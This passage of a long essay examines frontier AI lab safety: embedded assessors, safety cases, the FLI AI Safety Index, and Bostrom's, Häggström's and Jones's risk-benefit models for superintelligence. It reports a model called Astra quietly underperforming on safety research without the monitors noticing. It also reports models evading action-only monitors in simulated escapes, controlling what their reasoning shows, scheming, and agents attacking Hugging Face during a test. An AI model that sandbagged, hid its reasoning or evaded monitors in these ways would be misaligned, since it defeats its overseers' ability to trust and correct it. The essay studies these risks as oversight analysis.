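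In the example of model M, these measures would make the monitor miss fewer attempts and the isolation fail less often. They would do much less to address the 3% chance that M is hiding its aims, because the company would still be testing its safeguards only against behaviour it knew how to produce.

### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access as OpenAI employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. Software companies commonly ask for such a delay because attackers can exploit a published flaw. The case for delay is weaker when assessors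 find that a model the company is still using is misaligned.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

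Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This project comes closest to providing the evidence missing from the example, since it examines whether training rewards a model for undermining its overseers. Finding such behaviour would show that a safety case is wrong, but the weight of a negative result would depend on how likely the assessors were to detect the behaviour if it existed.

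Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that their access does not match what Altman pledged. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will be a step towards that pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the pilots as fulfilling different commitments, made under an agreement with the White House.

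Apollo Research and Transluce describe their job as assessing and reporting. Their reports can embarrass a company into changing course, but they have less power than the nuclear regulator because a company willing to be embarrassed can carry on.

### Can anyone write a convincing case?

Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the July attack, argued in early 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases in time. By this he meant auditable arguments that a company's activities would carry a total existential risk of less than about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance that a company would succeed in making such a case at under 20% if, within four years, it built AI that outperformed the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

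One obstacle was security. The company would have to protect the model from the most determined spying by the most capable governments, and he doubted that any company could do so in four years without crippling its own work.

The other was scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. Even if nearly all the evidence were encouraging, Greenblatt could imagine lowering his estimate of its likelihood only to about 3%. To reach 0.25%, a company would then need safeguards that work even against a scheming model and cut the risk by another factor of 12. He thought a company might well be unable to do this without falling far behind less careful rivals.

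He also expected companies to go ahead without a safety case. He thought they would probably continue even if they believed they were creating a 5% existential risk every year, although some might stop if the risk were above 50%. He did not want the more responsible companies to stop alone, because they could use their powerful models to reduce the risk from everyone else. Amodei's reason for keeping Anthropic in the race is similar. This approach would leave the world relying on companies that could not show they were safe.

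OpenAI's pauses do not refute this prediction. They lasted weeks, whereas Greenblatt was writing about a delay of many years.

The AI Futures Project, which supports a long slowdown, objects to using safety cases to decide when companies should pause. Writing for the project, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement while the company pressed them to approve. He expects companies to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

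Westover also thinks that safety cases come too late if they only block the release of dangerous models. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves might also steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous itself. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they apply to training as well as release, but they would still let research continue at full speed until someone judged the next training run too dangerous.

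Westover would prefer direct limits on AI research, such as a rule that companies may not use models less than six months old to develop new ones. Such a rule needs no theory of how to prove a model safe, and an inspector could check whether companies comply. But it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and it might make companies pause for too long, which is Westover's complaint about safety cases.

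Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, reply to critics such as Greenblatt that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. AI researchers typically propose testing a finished model to decide whether it may be released. Aerospace engineers base the case for an aeroplane's safety on the decisions they made throughout its design, not just on its not having crashed in tests, and they keep revising the case until the aeroplane is retired.

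On this view, an AI company should begin its safety case before training. It would ask, for example, whether to adopt a design that makes a model more capable but its reasoning harder to read. It would also examine its own organisation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that safe working practices matter more as models become more capable, whereas earlier work had treated them as relevant mainly to weak models. OpenAI's experience supports this. A team there noticed warning signs in late May, and the company later admitted that it should have responded sooner. Feakins and colleagues also agree with part of Greenblatt's criticism. He thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence about risk, and they reply that a proper safety case does that. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to justify a decision already made.

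They are probably right that starting earlier would produce better safety cases, and it might have caught several of the failures that led to the July attack. But AI developers have no established theory of which training decisions produce an honest model. Long, another York researcher, argues that applying safety engineering to advanced AI runs into basic, unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent systems work. Better procedures can help by showing a company exactly what it doesn't know, but someone still has to do the research to answer those questions.

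OpenAI can fairly say that its rules are improving and compare well with what it did in June. To call itself safe in the absolute sense, it would need the kind of safety case that it still describes as an aspiration.

### A shared threshold for monitoring

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier labs accept common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people's abilities grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate at each threshold before continuing. Labs would use several tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

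Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. If all the important labs, including those in China, agreed to stop at the same point, that would remove much of the commercial pressure on a careful company.

OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model. In the example of model M, most of the reduction in risk came from the monitor, which cut the risk by a factor of 1,000. Researchers can also measure some of a monitor's mistakes today, so monitoring is a more practical place to start than estimating the probability of extinction.

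Recent evidence suggests a strict version of the check would be hard to pass. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escapes from weak isolation, recent models also more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions than earlier models did.

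OpenAI found a related problem in Astra, the model for which it had introduced universal monitoring. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and 16% when they presented matching tasks as capabilities work. Astra did not say that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

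The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would have been right in many of those cases, so the motive may have been harmless. The more serious problem for a safety case is that the model behaved differently depending on the work's apparent purpose, and the monitors didn't catch it. A company that uses such a model for safety research would also have to ask whether some of its evidence came from work the model had quietly done badly.

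OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold lies or what a lab must do to pass it. A demanding standard might stop OpenAI's own current models, while a lenient one would let every lab continue and claim to have passed a shared safety check.

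## The AI Safety Index: what an outside panel found

Anthropic and OpenAI decide most of what the public learns about their safety work. Twice a year, a panel of outside experts grades them and their rivals on the available evidence. The latest grades, published in July, are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is the campaigning think tank that published Stuart Russell's demand that the yearly risk be no higher than one in 100 million, and Russell is on the panel.

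### How the panel grades a company

The institute chose nine companies, mainly from a public ranking of the most capable models, and made sure North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They used documents available by 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous one.

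The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven specialists in machine learning and AI policy gave each company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise. They worked from written descriptions of each grade but decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to points (4 for an A, 2 for a C, 0 for an F), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

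| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

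Since December 2025 four companies' overall grades had fallen, and only Meta's had risen.

The text of the index doesn't always match its tables. In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute writes that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in the table beside it is a D+. The full report repeats the sentence, but its main table and its chapter on existential safety also give D+ as the highest grade, so D+ is almost certainly right. The full report also gives OpenAI an overall C+ in one place, although the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

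Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic had received no points for it, its overall score would have been about 2.4, still enough for a C+ and first place.

### What an A for existential safety would take

This domain has four indicators: a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models it uses in-house, its published safety research, and its support for outside safety researchers.

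To earn an A, a company needs a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards" and research plans for alignment and for preventing loss of control. It should be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and reliably stop it from escaping. It should also say in advance what would make it halt development, and how it would stop its own staff from using a superintelligence to seize power. An F means the company has no credible strategy or is adding to the danger.

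The institute found that none of the nine companies had published a strategy that explains how it would control AI with human-level or greater abilities. It also found that none had published a quantitative safety plan, which would put an upper bound on the chance that control or alignment fails.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoided an F because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Between 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic published 46 pieces of safety research relevant to extreme risks, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta nine and Alibaba four. The institute found none from the other four companies.

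The institute reports in its summary that panelists judged even the most constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". Those efforts include Anthropic's filters against misuse, Google DeepMind's promises to monitor its models and Meta's new rules on loss of control. The phrase may come from a single reviewer, who called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". But several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement and risking an irreversible loss of control.

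One reviewer also criticized the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tools by 2027 that can "reliably detect most model problems", but a deceptive model might be among the problems they miss. The reviewer's objection is fair but incomplete, because detection can help prevent harm if people act on what they detect. OpenAI, however, had early signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face and did not act on them in time.

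### The retreat from promises to pause

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. These four companies also received the highest overall grades.

The change is clearest at Google DeepMind. In the first version of its safety framework, the company wrote that in some circumstances it "would put on hold further deployment or development". The second version said its response "may involve" a hold, and the third made no such commitment. Meta's rules used to require it to stop development at its highest danger level and not to release a model at the level below. In April 2026 it replaced these rules with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

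OpenAI's case is less clear. It once promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Since April 2025 it has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is still a real commitment, but the reviewers object to the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and one reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

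Russell goes further in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, accusing companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what the frameworks say, since Meta still requires safeguards and OpenAI still promises to halt in the worst case. Weaker promises also don't always lead to weaker conduct. After the index came out, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed its next model, though their current policies didn't require them to.

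In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided rivals in several countries stopped at the same time and on terms everyone could check. This position is consistent with dropping a promise to stop alone. But the institute objects that neither company has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The only company response in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* came from Mistral, which isn't one of the four. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can run and modify the models. It complained that the index penalises this approach. It argued that customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe.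 The point about concentrated power is good, but customers can also remove safeguards, and publishing weights doesn't stop Mistral from publishing a safety framework too, as it promised in 2024.

### Safety frameworks compared with older industries

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined less material than the panel did but in much more detail. Working for SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, they scored 12 companies on their published safety frameworks alone, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. A company gets 0% for a criterion it never mentions, 25% for one it addresses with few details and 100% for meeting the highest standard. It scores higher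 for saying it "will" do something than for saying it "may consider" it.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do far better without inventing new practices.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether each company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A full definition gives both a probability and a severity, but a company could earn some credit with a number of deaths, a sum of money or even a description of a scenario. All 12 companies scored below 25%. They tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

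A company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it or see when it changes. xAI shows why this matters, because a draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in hacking tests, and xAI published the final framework in August.

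Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since older industries had decades to develop their methods. They checked only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite, so Anthropic's score may no longer apply.

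The study and the index both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but their agreement is weaker confirmation because they are not fully independent. The institute's reviewers did the grading themselves, but for safety frameworks the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

### What the grades can show

Grades like these reward companies for what they disclose. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Z.ai, for example, said in the survey that it had an unpublished internal strategy for existential risk. It got an F, and nobody outside the company knows whether the strategy is any good. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers that the grades do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

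A published plan may also leave out the situation that turns out to matter. The institute's evidence included OpenAI's plan for monitoring its in-house coding agents, in which another model reads everything the agents write. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking a test, and the reviewers could not tell from the plan how well OpenAI was monitoring its tests.

The index rewards disclosure partly by design, because the institute wants to put reputational pressure on companies. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies.

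The grades also don't measure the probability of a catastrophe, which depends on what a company can build as well as how careful it is. The institute describes Anthropic, its top-ranked company, as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. In the invented example used earlier, Anthropic had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose Mistral, the bottom-ranked company, is so careless that it would have a 50% chance of causing one if it built superintelligence first, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting there first. Its risk is then 0.05%, so Anthropic would be 100 times as likely as Mistral to cause a catastrophe.

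Several reviewers publicly advocate tighter limits on AI. Besides Russell, they include David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute itself campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that call. Grading companies on their support for the grader's own campaign is hard to defend. The effect on grades is probably small, though. Cumming reports that Z.ai's chief executive signed the call, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing, the domain that includes this indicator.

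The institute responds that it chose reviewers for their expertise and checked that they had no conflicts of interest. It also averages their grades and publishes the evidence they saw, but accepts that the reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". Because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the other reviewers.

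The findings that bear most directly on whether a lab is safe depend less on the panel's opinions, because readers can check them. Anyone can compare the three versions of Google DeepMind's framework, or search for a company's published bound on the chance of losing control. A reader who thinks extinction is very unlikely could accept these findings and still object to the F grades, arguing that a company doesn't need a detailed plan for something so unlikely, and the index can't settle that disagreement.

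Anthropic's first place shows only that it did better than the other eight companies, and it could have come first with a D if they had done badly enough. The grades for existential safety are closer to an absolute measure, because the institute asked reviewers to judge every company against the same written standard, so all nine could have earned an A. Anthropic's D+ therefore means that the panel thought its preparations were poor.

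Even this standard, which calls for "quantitative safeguards", sets no maximum level of risk, so a company with a thorough, well-supported plan that held the chance of losing control to 5% might qualify for an A. People outside the company would then at least know the size of the risk and could decide whether to accept it.

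## A taxi jump and a risky operation: whether benefits can justify the risk

Even if we knew how large the risk is, we would still have to decide whether AI's benefits justify it. Two thought experiments give opposite answers. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares releasing a powerful AI to jumping a car across an opening bridge. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

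### The taxi at the bridge

You are in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger says no. Häggström thought Sam Altman of OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2025, when he was about to release GPT-5, and that other labs face it with each more powerful model. The argument runs roughly like this:

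1. Releasing ever more powerful AI might kill everyone, and no developer has shown that the risk is small.
2. That loss would be far greater than the benefit the developer hopes for.
3. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk, without their permission, for a much smaller benefit.
4. So developers should not release these systems until they have shown that the risk is small.

Häggström admits that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, far more is at stake on both sides, and the taxi driver at least asks. He thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint.

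Jumping a canal in a taxi to save five minutes is a bad trade at a 1% risk of death because the benefit is so small. A passenger with 40 years left to live would lose 146 days on average, and the jump would be worth taking only if the chance of a fatal crash were below about one in four million. But if the passenger were bleeding to death and the only hospital was across the canal, a 1% risk might be well worth taking. The taxi story therefore can't show that the benefits of AI are too small to justify its risk.

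Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hoped AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure for himself, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He warns against allowing a 2% risk for each new model, since humanity would then probably be extinct after 35 releases.

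### The operation

Bostrom accepts that the risk may be large but rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which people can simply decline to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will follow unless medicine improves enormously. He compares humanity to a heart patient who can live with a growing danger of a fatal attack or have bypass surgery, which might kill at once but could give many more years. His argument can be put in five steps:

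1. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
2. A superintelligence that worked as intended could stop ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.
3. The better choice for people now alive is the one that gives them more expected years of good life.
4. Superintelligence would give them more, even if it were quite likely to kill them.
5. So it is in their interest that somebody builds it, unless waiting would make it much safer.

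A healthy 20-year-old has a yearly chance of dying of about 0.07%. Someone who kept that rate for life would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

With a more modest gain, from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

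This calculation assumes a choice between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying in that year. His formulas imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk is already below p, the launch should be immediate.

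Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at one in 40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years that people have left. This makes short delays look too harmful, because most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next five. In a population of 8.2 billion, a 2.5% rate would mean 205 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76%. The table shows how much the correction matters.

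| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch at this risk, using Bostrom's death rate | Launch at this risk, using today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. People now alive should want the launch immediately if we use Bostrom's death rate, but if we use today's death rate, they should want to wait several years, until the risk is around 6%. Under the corrected model, a large risk is still acceptable, but the argument for hurrying is much weaker.

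In more elaborate versions, Bostrom allows for people who care less about the distant future or value their thousandth year less than their next one, but the best delay is usually still short. His practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers would then have the actual system to study.

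That advice only works if the danger begins at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Häggström adds that a model skilled enough at manipulation could manipulate its testers. A lab that hurried to build superintelligence might therefore face the worst of the danger before its careful pause began.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

People expect AI to bring wealth as well as longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

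In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

1% × v < 10%, so v < 10

A year of life in the United States is usually valued at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them.

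The answer then depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, starting would be worthwhile only if v were below 5, so Americans, whose v is higher, should not start.

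Jones also considers a single gamble in which humanity takes the whole risk at once and, if it survives, gets permanently faster growth. The table gives the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and if it makes consumption infinite overnight. The columns with longer lives assume that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

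| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Once γ is well above 1, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a year of life. That limit doesn't apply to extra years. Jones's model discounts future years at 1% plus the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a whole life worth a third more. That alone justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

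These results largely explain why the two thought experiments disagree. Häggström imagines a useful product, while Bostrom imagines a cure for ageing. If γ is 2 or 3, a lab that promises only prosperity can justify a risk of a few per cent at most. To justify a risk of 10%, which is what some people inside the labs estimate, it must also promise much longer lives.

### People who are not yet born

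Both calculations in favour of launching early can change completely when future generations count. Suppose humanity can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait 50 years and launch it with a risk of 1%. With Bostrom's figures, the prospects are:

| | Launch now | Wait 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years for each person now alive | 1,120 | 426 |
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 80% | 99% |

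In the first row, launching now is better because 71% of the people now alive would die during the wait. Across eight billion people, waiting would mean about 5.6 trillion fewer expected years of life.

The calculation favors waiting once it includes people who might live later. Häggström cites an estimate from Bostrom's earlier work of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, based on assumptions meant to be conservative. Waiting raises their chance of existing by 19 percentage points, which adds 1.9 quadrillion expected lives. If each lasted only 70 years, the gain would be about 24,000 times the loss to people now alive. Someone who cared about a future person only a thousandth as much as a living one would still choose to wait.

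The reversal depends on later generations still being able to get superintelligence if this one refuses it. In Jones's model the choice is now or never, so refusing the gamble also denies longer lives to every later generation. Giving the future more weight then raises the acceptable risk above 90%. If superintelligence wouldn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight instead lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. People who care about the distant future should therefore refuse a large risk if they expect a safer chance later, but may have to accept it if they think this is the only chance.

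When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, many readers objected that he had left future people out. One compared his standpoint to that of a sociopath willing to kill anyone in the way of a goal. The comparison is unfair, since Bostrom counts everybody now alive equally, and a person can refuse to count merely possible people without being selfish. Bostrom replied that he wanted to work out the implications of a view he did not hold all things considered. In 2003 he had taken the opposite standpoint and shown that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely.

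Other readers made the better objection that existing people care about what happens after they die. They want their children to have good lives, and they don't want the world to end. One reader suggested a modest assumption, that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a purely self-interested population should wait eight months before launch. A population willing to make that sacrifice should wait nearly 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

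In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley warn against basing public policy on concern for future generations, because taking that concern seriously would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which democratic governments can't ask for. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses what Americans pay to avoid other dangers to estimate that removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future people are given no weight.

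### Consent, and who gets the benefit

A heart patient hears the odds and consents to surgery, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whom superintelligence might kill. One LessWrong reader complained that the surgery comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores the patient's wishes and leaves a planner to decide when to operate. jefftk (2026) avoids this problem with a different comparison in *Why I'm Scared About AI*. In it, the companies have strapped everyone into an unfinished aeroplane that is speeding towards the edge of a canyon. The passengers may want to fly, but they would like somebody to brake and finish the plane first.

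Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply to a whole planet. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large project, and much of the technology that made people rich would never have existed. If a majority decides, some people face the risk against their will. He settles for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Writing in 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

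A defender of the labs could reply that people dying of cancer haven't consented to a delay either. This is a fair point, so the absence of consent doesn't automatically favour caution. But most people judge a company that kills someone more harshly than one that fails to invent a cure. And a cancer patient's wish to take a desperate gamble doesn't give a surgeon the right to operate on other people without their consent.

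The benefits may not go to the people who bear the risk. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence soonest, because they have least to lose and can't wait as long. Giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed. In Jones's model, people with lower incomes would also accept more risk. With risk aversion (γ) at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth 2.5 times their yearly consumption (v), instead of 6 times for the average American. That person would accept a 2% yearly risk that the average American would refuse.

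By that logic, the founders of AI companies, who are already very rich, should be among the most cautious people. But they may hope for other rewards. Bostrom mentions in passing that those who take part in a successful launch "might gain disproportionate profits and glory", but leaves this out of his analysis. Any judgement of the labs should take these rewards into account, because someone who expects to be among the most powerful people in history will accept a larger risk than someone who expects cheaper software.

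The poor gain from the gamble only if they share in its results, and in Bostrom's main models, everyone gets the same long life. A LessWrong reader noticed that a footnote allows x, the chance that everyone dies, to also mean the share of humanity that dies. An AI that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would then pass the simple test, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42 even though nearly everyone would lose. Bostrom doesn't endorse such a trade, and his later models give less weight to very long lives.

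Other readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that death may not be the worst outcome, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everybody else in servitude. The model leaves out lives that are worse than death, and including them would lower the risk worth taking. Bostrom points to an error in the other direction. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

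### The cost of waiting

At 62 million deaths a year, if superintelligence would cure all disease, delaying it by one year would lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.76% risk of extinction. A delay for the sake of people now alive therefore makes sense only if each year is expected to reduce the risk by more than 0.76 percentage points. This isn't a demanding condition when the risk is 10% or more and research is making progress, but it probably is when the risk is already down to 1%.

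Some of those deaths might be preventable without superintelligence, and these don't count against a delay. Weaker AI already helps to develop drugs, and progress against ageing could come from ordinary medicine. Assuming the risk of launching falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives 19% as the risk at which to launch if people have an average of 40 years left to live, but 8% if medicine alone raises that to 100. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait, but says it has been slow. One of his readers objected that he treats it as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) similarly adds economic growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI to Jones's model, which also weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

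Some people fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money. If a pause broke that momentum, the money might not return for a long time, and progress would depend on slow improvements in computer chips. Bostrom adds that a world authority could keep postponing superintelligence the way a swimmer who dreads cold water keeps putting off getting in, especially if the people in charge were always healthy and comfortable. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single body controlled the timing.

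This objection is serious for people who count only those now alive. Suppose a pause meant to be short would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but might last beyond everyone's lifetime. Ignoring deaths during the pause, a 12% chance of that happening would cancel the benefit, because each person would be giving up a good chance of 1,400 more years of life for a certain 40. The objection is weaker for anyone who cares about later generations, because those generations could end a pause they regretted but could not undo extinction.

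A badly designed pause can also add to the danger. Bostrom warns that the work might move to secret military projects or less careful countries, or that chips might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ends. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, and the lead is currently a few months at most. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

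### Worth taking and still not safe

The lowest risk in the table of launch times is 1%, and reaching it requires research to halve the danger every year. If Bostrom is right about everything, including whose interests count, launching at that risk could be the best available choice for everyone alive. The risk would still be a million times Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year.

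The best objection to separating "safe" from "worth the risk" comes from medicine. Doctors give patients chemotherapy that kills some of them, and regulators allow it because untreated cancer would kill more. People sometimes call such a drug "safe", meaning its benefits outweigh its risks for those who need it. A lab could ask to be called safe in the same sense.

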